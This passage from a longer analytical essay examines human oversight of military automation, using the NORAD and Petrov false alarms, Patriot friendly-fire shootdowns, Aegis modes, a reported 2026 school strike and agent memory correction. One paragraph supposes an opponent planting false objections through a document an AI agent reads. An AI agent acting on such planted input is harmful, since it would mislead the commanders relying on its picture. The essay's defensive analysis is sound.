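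The error rates themselves do not apply to operational pictures. Participants in the West Point survey gave an answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. An operational picture usually shows the label from the start, and an officer who has never formed an independent opinion may accept more than 8.3% of wrong labels. For the few labels that matter most, a commander could ask an operator to identify the contact from the raw data before seeing the software's answer.

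The survey's advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system should be right far more often, and that higher accuracy may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an officer reviews 50 labels per shift and 99% are right, a wrong one will appear about every second shift, after roughly 100 correct labels, and a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce that experience.

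Errors of omission are the largest gap in these experiments. The West Point design could not measure them, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The TADMUS trial came closer by asking teams which contacts mattered most, but it would have needed to leave a critical contact off the display's priority list to test whether teams noticed it. Errors of omission are probably the more common danger for a watch team, since a busy officer looks first at what the software has highlighted.

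Teams can also add their own mistakes. A second officer may catch the first one's error or repeat it, as may have happened on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and an experiment on individuals will not reveal it.

Exercises could fill several of these gaps at once. Trainers could run a crew's usual system for a week, insert a few false labels, hide a few real contacts and count how many of these errors the crew catches. They would have to do this on a closed network, because a false label on a live picture could mislead another ship.

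## Contesting: getting a wrong report corrected

A crew that spots a false label has to contest it to get it corrected on every screen. If the watch officer in the coastal example privately doubts the "hostile" label and just cancels the interception, the fishing boat is safe from that one patrol, but a neighbouring headquarters still sees a red symbol and may send a helicopter.

People with good evidence that a report is wrong do not always object. The captain of the USS Sides thought the aircraft approaching the Vincennes was an airliner, but he did not pass this on. An objection also has to reach someone who can change the record, in time for the correction to be used.

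### Disputed tracks on a data link

Units on Link 16, a military data link, settle most disagreements about position without discussion. Each unit gives its own track a quality number from 0 to 15 for how accurately it is measuring the object's position. The unit with the highest number normally has reporting responsibility. Another unit takes over if its number exceeds the first unit's by a set margin, or if the first unit stops reporting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that the accuracy of a reported track depends on the sensors that produced it, so track quality is a sensible basis for choosing a position.

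Radar accuracy is a poor basis for choosing which unit's identification to share. A destroyer with an accurate radar may be responsible for reporting an aircraft that a fighter pilot has just identified by eye. Other units then receive the destroyer's label, even though the pilot has better evidence of what the aircraft is.

Duplicate tracks arise when two units report one aircraft under different numbers. Software compares the two tracks' positions, courses and speeds, and if they match closely enough it merges them and drops one of the numbers. Operators can merge the tracks by hand if they notice the duplicate first, and they can separate tracks that the software has wrongly merged. If one track is labelled friendly and the other hostile, an operator normally has to resolve the conflict before the tracks are merged. Even a correct merger can cause confusion if the dropped number is later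 assigned to a different aircraft while someone still uses it for the original one, as may have happened on the Vincennes.

When the identity a unit has assigned to a track differs from the one it receives over the network, its console alerts the operator. The operator can accept the received identity or send a difference report, a standard message stating that the unit has assigned a different one. The units then usually discuss their evidence by voice. If they cannot agree, an officer with identification authority can issue a change data order, which tells every unit on the network to adopt a particular identity. Few officers hold this authority. In an air-defence operation it belongs to the area air defence commander, who can delegate it to regional commanders or individual ships.

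An officer who doubts that a track is hostile can argue for the Link 16 label "suspect", which keeps the question open, and does not have to prove that the track is harmless. "Suspect" replaced the older label "unknown, assumed enemy", which the crew of the Vincennes first gave the airliner.

The procedure depends heavily on the voice circuit because the standard messages have little room for reasons. In a battle the circuit may be too busy for a careful argument, and a quiet objection can go unheard, as reportedly happened with the Gettysburg. An identification rule may also restore a wrong label after an officer has corrected it, unless manual entries take precedence. There appear to be no published figures on how many difference reports lead to a correction or how long a correction takes.

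### The NORAD warnings and Stanislav Petrov

In three false warnings of nuclear attack, people disputed a machine's report within minutes. Two of the warnings came from the computers of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that warns of missile attack. The third came from a Soviet satellite system that Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was monitoring from a bunker south of Moscow.

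| | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 | September 26, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's report | A large Soviet missile attack | Two missiles from submarines, then changing numbers of missiles | One American missile, then four more |
| Independent evidence | Satellites and radars had detected no launch | Satellites and radars had detected no launch | None in time, because ground radars could not yet see missiles at that distance |
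| Time taken | About six minutes | Minutes | A few minutes to decide, and about 20 more to be sure |
| Who objected | NORAD's duty officers, who assessed warnings for the other commands | The duty controller at Strategic Air Command, who questioned the display, and NORAD's duty officers, who rejected it | Petrov, who assessed alarms and reported them to his superiors but could not launch missiles |

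In 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning system. Displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, all showed an attack because they received the same data. NORAD's officers learned more by contacting the sensor sites. By then, fighters had taken off and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

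The June 1980 warning began in the equipment that connected NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to show the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with a zero in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The resulting missile counts followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts, which was a reason to doubt them. NORAD had no sign of an attack when Strategic Air Command telephoned, but bomber crews had already gone to their aircraft and started the engines.

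NORAD's officers had the formal authority to say that no attack was under way, and the other commands accepted their judgement, but the display was harder to correct. False numbers kept appearing after the telephone call, and three days later the same fault, which engineers had not yet found, produced another false warning. GAO's report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) places the failures within a long computer upgrade that had suffered delays, rising costs and poor performance. In 1985, GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and blamed a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. Correcting both, along with a problem in the test facility, cost more than $16 million.

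Petrov had less evidence to work with. The computer rated the alarm as highly reliable, but the staff who examined the satellite's images could not confirm a launch. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he also distrusted the new system, so he reported the alarm as false. Soviet engineers later concluded that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Most of the public information about the alarm comes from Petrov and his former commander, who spoke about it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

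To put his first argument in numbers, suppose one real attack in 50 would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. A report of five missiles is then 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. The argument is strong if these assumptions are right, but it rests on a guess about American plans, and a small first strike on Soviet command posts was conceivable. Petrov later put his confidence at little better than even. A warning system that depends on such a guess is a poor one, even though his judgement was good.

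He also said his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping the log during the alarm. The reprimand seems absurd in the circumstances, though investigators did need a record of what the system had shown and when.

### If software had fused the sources first

In 1979 the officers could object because the sensor sites had their own data and someone there could answer a telephone. If those data had reached people only as a single fused number of incoming missiles, calculated by the computers that had accepted the test scenario, everyone the officers called would have seen the same false attack.

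Earlier fusion would have made no difference to the June 1980 fault. The chip corrupted messages after NORAD's computers had processed them, so even a perfect fused estimate could have arrived with twos in it. It helped that NORAD still had a display upstream of the chip.

Fusion might have helped Petrov if the designers had modelled the radars properly. A radar that detects nothing is no evidence against an attack in the first minutes after a launch, when the missiles would still be below its horizon, but it becomes strong evidence later. A program that accounted for this could have lowered its estimate of the probability of attack as the radars continued to detect nothing, without relying on anyone's guess about American strategy. Soviet engineers reportedly chose a similar remedy, comparing the system's alarms with data from a satellite in another orbit.

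A single fused figure can hide a disagreement between sensors that would prompt an officer to object. Suppose a display combines reports from two sensors and shows a 50% chance of attack. Both sensors may be unsure, or one may be reporting missiles while the other, which is working and should see them, detects nothing. The first case calls for more observations, and the second for someone to look for a fault. An officer can tell the two cases apart only if the display also shows each sensor's report.

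### A school in a target database

An entry in a target database can stay wrong for years, much longer than a missile alarm, which is over in half an hour. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The New York Times (2026) reported that by March 11 the military had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike, which used a Tomahawk missile, and that officials believed outdated targeting data might have caused it.

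The Pentagon has published no final account. In October its leaders planned to withhold the internal report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considered in November whether the strike broke the law of war, based on the evidence then available. Most of what follows therefore comes from press reports citing unnamed officials.

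The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy compound. It appears to have become a walled school between 2013 and 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. A former defence official quoted there said that once analysts have listed a building as a possible target, it might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike.

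The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change to the building in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The analyst put the objection in writing, but in a place where it could not change the record that others used.

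The later reviews were weak evidence that the entry was right. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photographs had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Several recent review dates can still make such an entry look well supported.

Commanders also had a more general warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and that two sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. This account and that of the lost note could both be true, since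 an alert about an entry's age is a reason to look again, while the analyst's note stated what had changed.

The number of alerts is not public, but an invented example can illustrate the work they might have required. If 300 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and each new check took 20 minutes, the checks would take 100 hours of work, or four hours for a team of 25. That delay would matter at the start of a war, but it is short compared with the years the entries had been out of date.

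AI's role is less clear. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined its sources into a common operating picture during the war. An old database entry can appear on such a map beside a drone image taken that minute. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence on Minab, and it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, but later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence, because the article lists old intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff as factors alongside overreliance on AI, and none of these reports describes an AI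 model misreading an image of the school.

The correction may also have been slow to reach others who needed it. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said US Central Command restricted the results to a handful of officers. Commanders still launching strikes could have used them. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. That may explain the missing review, but not why commanders could not learn what had gone wrong with the records they were still using.

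In July, US senator Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary what formal procedures let analysts report concerns about a target, and what procedures then require a review. Both questions matter because a better satellite image would not have helped without a way to report concerns and have them reviewed. A replacement for the 1980s target database is years behind schedule, The Decoder reports, and some targeting experts want software to compare entries with public maps and send discrepancies to a person. It would be easier to give each entry an expiry date and a named owner. Richard and colleagues suggest something similar for test results on agents.

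### Correcting what an agent concluded afterwards

The Minab record needed correcting in one database. With an agent that keeps a memory, a false report may already have led to many other entries by the time someone disputes it. In the earlier example, an agent inferred that a radar contact was a fishing boat heading south and stored this as a note. Suppose a drone films the contact at 0700 and shows that it is a patrol vessel. By then the agent has labelled the contact neutral, told a neighbouring headquarters that the southern sector contains no military ships, and recommended a route through that sector for a tanker. It has also sent its only available drone elsewhere for two hours.

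After correcting the label, which is the easy part, a person or program must find every conclusion that depended on the note and decide which of them still have other support. If a patrol aircraft separately searched part of the sector, the statement about that part can stand. The rest of the sector has to go back to "unknown", because disproving one claim does not establish the opposite. If the tanker has already sailed, withdrawing the recommendation from the database achieves nothing until somebody calls the captain. Nobody can recover the two hours of drone images that the agent did not collect.

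Part of correcting a wrong report is withdrawing the conclusions that depended on it. Computer scientists have had a method for this since 1979, when Jon Doyle, then at MIT, published a "truth maintenance system". It stores each conclusion with the reasons for it. If a reason turns out to be false, the program follows the stored links and withdraws any conclusion that has no other justification. There are also general standards for recording which data came from which. Both work best when each conclusion is a separate item with explicit links to what it was based on.

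Richard and colleagues describe agent memories stored as plain text, databases and graphs, among other forms. Deleting a false report from a database is simple, but correcting a paragraph that mixes it with nine true ones is harder, particularly if another agent has already paraphrased the paragraph. Someone must also mark the original report as disproved, or the agent may find it again the next night and draw the same conclusion.

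Small gaps in the recorded links add up. Suppose a false report leads to two items, each of those leads to two more, and so on for five steps, making 62 items in all. If the software recorded 95% of the links at each step, it can trace about 50 of these items and will leave about 12 in place. Most of the missed items are several steps from the false report, where a reader is least likely to suspect a connection.

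For military agents, this kind of correction is still mostly a plan. Airbus and the Brazilian researchers propose tracing a conclusion back to its sources, but a correction requires tracing forward from a source to every conclusion drawn from it, including those in other units' systems. Neither project has published measurements of this forward tracing. Richard and colleagues recommend monitoring agents in service for changes in behaviour, which could reveal that an agent has gone wrong but would not alone show which map entries to withdraw. They also warn that when agents delegate to one another, a failure reaches the operational picture sooner, which leaves less time to object before others rely on it.

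A log of who received each conclusion would be a useful first step, even without automatic withdrawal. A watch officer could use it to telephone the headquarters that had received the false report about the southern sector.

### The cost of easy objections

Making objections easy can introduce new errors, because people also dispute reports that are right. Suppose a picture has 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong. Officers object to 40 of the wrong labels and 95 of the 950 right ones. If every objection immediately changed a wrong label to a right one or a right label to a wrong one, the picture would end up with 105 wrong labels, more than twice as many as before.

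Now suppose each objection goes to a reviewer who reaches the right answer 90% of the time. The reviewer corrects 36 of the 40 wrong labels and wrongly changes about ten correct ones, which leaves about 24 wrong labels in total. This is a large improvement, but at four minutes each the 135 reviews take nine hours, which is more than one reviewer can do in a watch. A queue of minor disputes may also delay a dispute about an aircraft that is about to come within missile range.

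Data-link procedures already contain a reasonable compromise, since any unit can send a difference report but only some officers can order a change. A display could also mark the track as disputed as soon as the objection arrives, while leaving the old label visible. Other units would then know to look for more evidence before relying on the label. Reviewers could take disputes in order of the harm an error might cause, rather than in order of arrival.

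An opponent who could enter false objections, perhaps through a document that an agent reads, might use the mark to cast doubt on every correct hostile label before an attack. Objections therefore need a verified sender and a stated reason. But a long form with compulsory fields would discourage the junior analyst who has noticed a football pitch in a satellite photograph and has two minutes to report it. A button that sends the image to the record's owner would probably be enough for that analyst, provided the owner has to answer.

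## Overriding: authority and time to stop the machine

A reviewer may need minutes or hours to settle a disputed label, which is too long when a missile is about to be launched. An override, such as cancelling the patrol boat's interception in the coastal example, stops the action while the dispute is unresolved.

To override the machine, the officer needs the authority to stop the action without first asking someone who may be busy or out of contact. The officer also needs a working means of stopping it, such as a switch or a radio link to the patrol boat, and an intervention window long enough to use that means.

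### Consent and veto

Some systems act only if a person consents, and others act unless a person vetoes the action. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, can work either way. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. The operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it.

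The same display can be used whether the system needs the operator's consent to fire or fires unless the operator vetoes it. Suppose a screen shows a red symbol, a recommendation to fire and a countdown from 25 seconds. If the operator does nothing, no missile is launched in the consent mode, but one is launched in the veto mode. The operator has to know which mode is on, but the symbol and the countdown don't show it.

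The better arrangement depends partly on how often the software is right. Suppose an operator misses 5% of recommendations through distraction. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are right, requiring consent prevents 4.5 justified launches per 100 recommendations on average, while relying on a veto allows 0.5 mistaken ones. If only 10 of every 100 are right, requiring consent prevents 0.5 justified launches, while relying on a veto allows 4.5 mistaken ones.

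In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, proposed rating a system separately on four functions instead of giving it one overall level. Patriot's two modes look like this on their scheme:

| Function | Semi-automatic mode (consent) | Automatic mode (veto) |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar detects and tracks objects | The same |
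| Analysing it | Software classifies objects; people add what they know from elsewhere | The same |
| Choosing an action | Software recommends; the operator must authorise | Software fires unless the operator halts it |
| Carrying it out | The missile steers itself; the operator can abort it in flight | The same |

The modes differ in only one row, and they are one level apart on the ten-level scale that the three researchers used for decisions. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The functions in the first two rows produce the operational picture, and they are highly automated in both modes. If that picture shows a missile that isn't there, requiring consent helps only if the operator has some reason to doubt it.

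### Ninety seconds

Suppose a sensor report reaches a command centre 90 seconds before someone has to decide whether to fire.

| Event | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | – | 90 seconds |
| Software processes and displays it | 20 seconds | 70 seconds |
| The officer notices it | 15 seconds | 55 seconds |
| A second source answers the officer's query | 30 seconds | 25 seconds |

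The intervention window is 55 seconds because it starts when the officer learns of the report. The officer has 25 seconds to weigh the two sources and act. If a cancellation takes 10 seconds to reach the missile crew, the officer has 15 seconds left to think.

If the second source needs 60 seconds instead of 30, its evidence will arrive too late. If the launch requires the officer's consent, the officer can withhold it and accept the risk that the threat is real. An officer who has only a veto must either stop the launch without that evidence or let it go ahead.

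These figures hold only if the officer has nothing else to do. At 60 recommendations an hour, one officer has a minute for each. At 240 an hour, the officer has 15 seconds for each, half the time the second source needs to respond.

Even 60 an hour is too many if they arrive irregularly. Each takes the officer 55 seconds, 30 for the query and 25 for judgement, so 60 of them take 55 minutes. But when several arrive together, the later ones wait. For random arrivals, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about five minutes in the long run, far longer than the 90 seconds available. At 30 an hour, the average wait is still 23 seconds, which would use up nearly all the time for judgement.

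Richard and colleagues point out that when agents produce the recommendations, the officer's workload depends on how fast the software works rather than on how many people are on watch. The officer therefore has the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. They also cite studies of people supervising remote vehicles, in which the time available was one of the best predictors of a successful takeover, often better than experience.

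### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to stop ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage. But Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

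The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on March 23. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the software's description of an anti-radiation missile. That description covered missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought it should have covered only those that Iraq was known to have.

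The battery sent an IFF request and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

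According to CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021), Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the launch and did. The three failures that CNAS counts as independent (the classification, the IFF system and the human operator) were partly linked. The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a crew that saw "missile" and "no reply" on the screen was partly counting the same evidence twice. The British inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the classification.

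The crew had the authority to hold fire and could do so, since the system needed their approval to fire. Accounts conflict on how much time they had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two may have measured from different events, such as the first appearance of the track and the recommendation to fire, but neither explains its figure. A minute might have been enough for a radio call through the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would not have been.

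Even without a call, waiting might have prevented the shootdown. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But delay would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. The British inquiry, however, listed those same rules among the causes.

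### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. This let Patriot stay in automatic mode without firing and, in effect, added a consent step to a veto system.

On April 2, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. Hawley recounts that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the missile switched on its own seeker, it apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

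Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that was a deliberate order to fire, the main fault was the false track. In Hawley's account, the crew also lost control of the mode, because a command that sounded like preparation removed the last barrier to a launch. A display warning that the "ready" command would fire at the current track could have prevented that.

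An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, because it judged that there was enough evidence by then to justify an abort. Hawley calls this hindsight, and he is probably right that a director who believed a missile was incoming had no reason to abort the one launched against it.

### Why the Patriot crews approved

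The Defense Science Board describes an operating method that was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 flights per missile. The board estimated that some 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two mistaken engagements. US units made 11 engagements, of which two (18%) were mistaken.

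Operators could not have learned that error rate from experience. But Hawley reports that the Army's own tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and that this information never reached the training courses. Army investigators criticised the training for "rote drills". According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had declined.

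After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, removed crews' authority to fire instead of improving the judgement behind it. Crews could not fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

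The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army rewrote the software and taught crews how to question a classification. But in a 2006 test of the new software, Hawley found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard.

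### How Aegis crews set automatic responses

The Navy's Aegis system also offers both arrangements. Kahn and colleagues compare it with Patriot in their 2024 study of automation bias. Under a setting called Auto SM, Aegis identifies threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must fire manually. Under Auto-Special, it fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless someone halts it. Separate settings control IFF requests and identity labels, and the crew can switch these on individually or together.

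Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. A crew that can automate identification but keep the decision to fire, or the reverse, has more chances to intervene. It also has more settings to remember, and the F/A-18 case shows how dangerous forgetting one can be.

In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy has several sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis could do it alone. But under a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A person following that rule will make the same mistake as a program following it. The captain of the USS Gettysburg, for example, decided for himself to fire at friendly aircraft.

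A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran has renewed interest in these cases. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* compares it with the Tornado and the Gettysburg, and argues that the fog of war is a poor excuse for forces with billion-dollar technology. The earlier accidents suggest otherwise, because faults in expensive equipment created much of the confusion. To judge whether automation contributed in Kuwait, the public would need to know which mode the system was in, what the crew saw, how long they had and whom they could ask. Such findings can be slow to appear; Ricks reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18.

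### When approval becomes routine

The approval rate is a poor measure of human review, but commanders may rely on it because most recommendations do not end in an accident. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. An attentive reviewer rejects eight of the ten and, by mistake, five of the 990 right ones. An inattentive reviewer who rejects 13 at random has the same approval rate, 98.7%, but will probably catch none of the wrong ones.

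Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both as a system becomes more reliable and as approval becomes a habit. They add that when people approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. That is true when reviewers are inattentive, but attentive reviewers still stop most of the bad recommendations.

Better records could distinguish the two:

| Record | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
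|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Rejects most of them | Approves most of them |
| Reasons for rejection | Cites specific evidence, often from outside the system | Gives vague or repeated reasons |
| Review times | Takes longer over difficult cases | Takes about the same time over all of them |

Planted errors are the most direct test, but the organisers need a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Planted errors also make mistakes more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. That distorts the measurement but may be a good reason to keep planting errors. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". On a live system, the software would have to stop a planted recommendation from taking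 effect if the reviewer approved it.

Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. A reason such as "the carrier says its aircraft is landing now" shows that the reviewer looked beyond the screen, and someone can check it later. But a record of rejections alone leaves out most of the reviewers' work. Asking reviewers for their reasons for one approval in 50, chosen at random, would show whether they can explain their approvals too.

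Review times are easy to collect but can mislead. If the second source takes 30 seconds to answer, someone who approves in four seconds has not waited for it. But an experienced officer may need only four seconds for an obvious case, and a long review time may include a telephone call. If commanders set a minimum time, people will learn to wait that long before approving, without necessarily checking any more carefully.

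### Contacts that never appear

Nobody can veto a recommendation that the software did not make, or withhold consent from a decision to leave something out. One Aegis setting, Drop-Track, automatically removes tracks from an operator's display if they meet set criteria for false tracks, such as those caused by weather. This is useful because false tracks from rain would otherwise hide real aircraft, but the setting also removes the track of a small boat if it meets the criteria.

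The officer may have full authority to restore the boat and a button that would do it, but there is no intervention window because the officer never learns that the software removed the boat. Records of approvals and rejections will not show the mistake, because they cover only the contacts that were displayed, and the officer could have judged all of those correctly.

An officer can override an omission only by questioning the rule that caused it. The display could show how many tracks each rule has hidden and let the officer bring them back. A sudden rise from 20 hidden tracks to 200 would be worth investigating, although rain might be the only cause.

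Spot checks can help, but random ones are weak when real contacts are rare. Suppose the software drops 5,000 tracks in a day and ten of them are boats. An officer who reviews 100 of the dropped tracks at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of the ten. The officer would do better to start with tracks that only just met the criteria for being dropped, and those close to the ship. Crews could also send out their own boat at a known time and see whether it stays on the screen.

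### Defences that cannot wait

Defenders of automatic modes reply that some attacks leave no time for any of this. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres per second arrives 90 seconds after it first appears on a ship's radar, 27 km away. A missile three times as fast arrives in 30 seconds, less than the 35 seconds that processing and noticing took in the earlier example. If eight of the slower missiles arrive together, the officer's 25 seconds for judgement allow about three seconds for each.

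Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives this as the reason Patriot and Aegis have fully autonomous modes. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles, also has an automatic mode, and navies have used it for decades. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* cites Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as evidence that such weapons are effective and accurate. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts the argument in the case of mass missile attacks, and warns that an operator who interferes too much can also cause a defence to fail.

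Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds a case in which human intervention is the greater danger. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example applies well to carrying out an action but less well to identifying a contact. The flight computer controls a familiar aircraft in a well-understood manoeuvre, while an air-defence system has to classify objects whose owners may be trying to deceive it.

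The argument from speed also applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. Neither Patriot crew in 2003 faced a mass attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado were dealing with a single track, and a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft.

People can set limits in advance for attacks that are too fast for them to intervene. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification, describes crews entering "doctrine" by hand to select and adjust a ship's automatic reactions. A crew might allow automatic fire only at objects above a certain speed, inside a certain sector, for the next ten minutes. The Defense Science Board also suggested safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. People can discuss such limits for hours and test them against recorded traffic, so they have time for judgement that they would lack during an attack.

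Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for action even earlier, with certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Army changed Patriot's software and training after 2003, so later improvement is possible, but the 2006 test suggests it is difficult.

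Limits work only if the measurements behind them are right. A narrower description of Iraqi missiles might have saved the Tornado. A rule that allowed automatic fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Requiring more than one sensor to agree might have helped in the F/A-18 case, if a second radar free of the interference had been watching the same area.

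Limits can also stay in force after the situation they suit has changed. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or returning bombers to hit. Hawley says the Army adopted it without thinking hard enough about the difference. A crew could reduce that risk by making automatic mode switch back to consent after a set time, or as soon as friendly aircraft enter the sector, so that someone has to decide whether the limits still fit the traffic.

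## Whether a human decision amounts to human control

Officials often defend military AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The Pentagon, for example, promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision that Agent Network informs. The reasoning behind such assurances is roughly this:

1. A person authorises every use of force.
2. Whoever authorises an act controls it.
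3. Therefore people control every use of force.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is false for air defences in automatic mode but true for a strike that an officer orders through Maven. Premise 2 is doubtful even for such a strike, because software helped select what the officer saw.

### What the person who authorises controls

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical strike of this kind. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The available weapon has a larger blast radius, so the software gives a new estimate of harm to civilians. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that estimate against the risk that the target will escape.

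All three people can object, but they all rely on the same estimate. If it wrongly shows an occupied apartment block as empty, even a careful commander may approve the strike. The commander decides whether to fire the weapon, but doesn't control whether it kills the families in the block.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Roughly, people control a system if what it does varies with their reasons, and if someone involved understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Here the commander would have reason to hold fire if people lived in the block, but the strike goes ahead whether or not anyone lives there. The strike therefore fails the test, even though the commander could have refused it.

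Software also determines which options nobody considers, as in the earlier example of agents that reduced 5,000 reports to three options.

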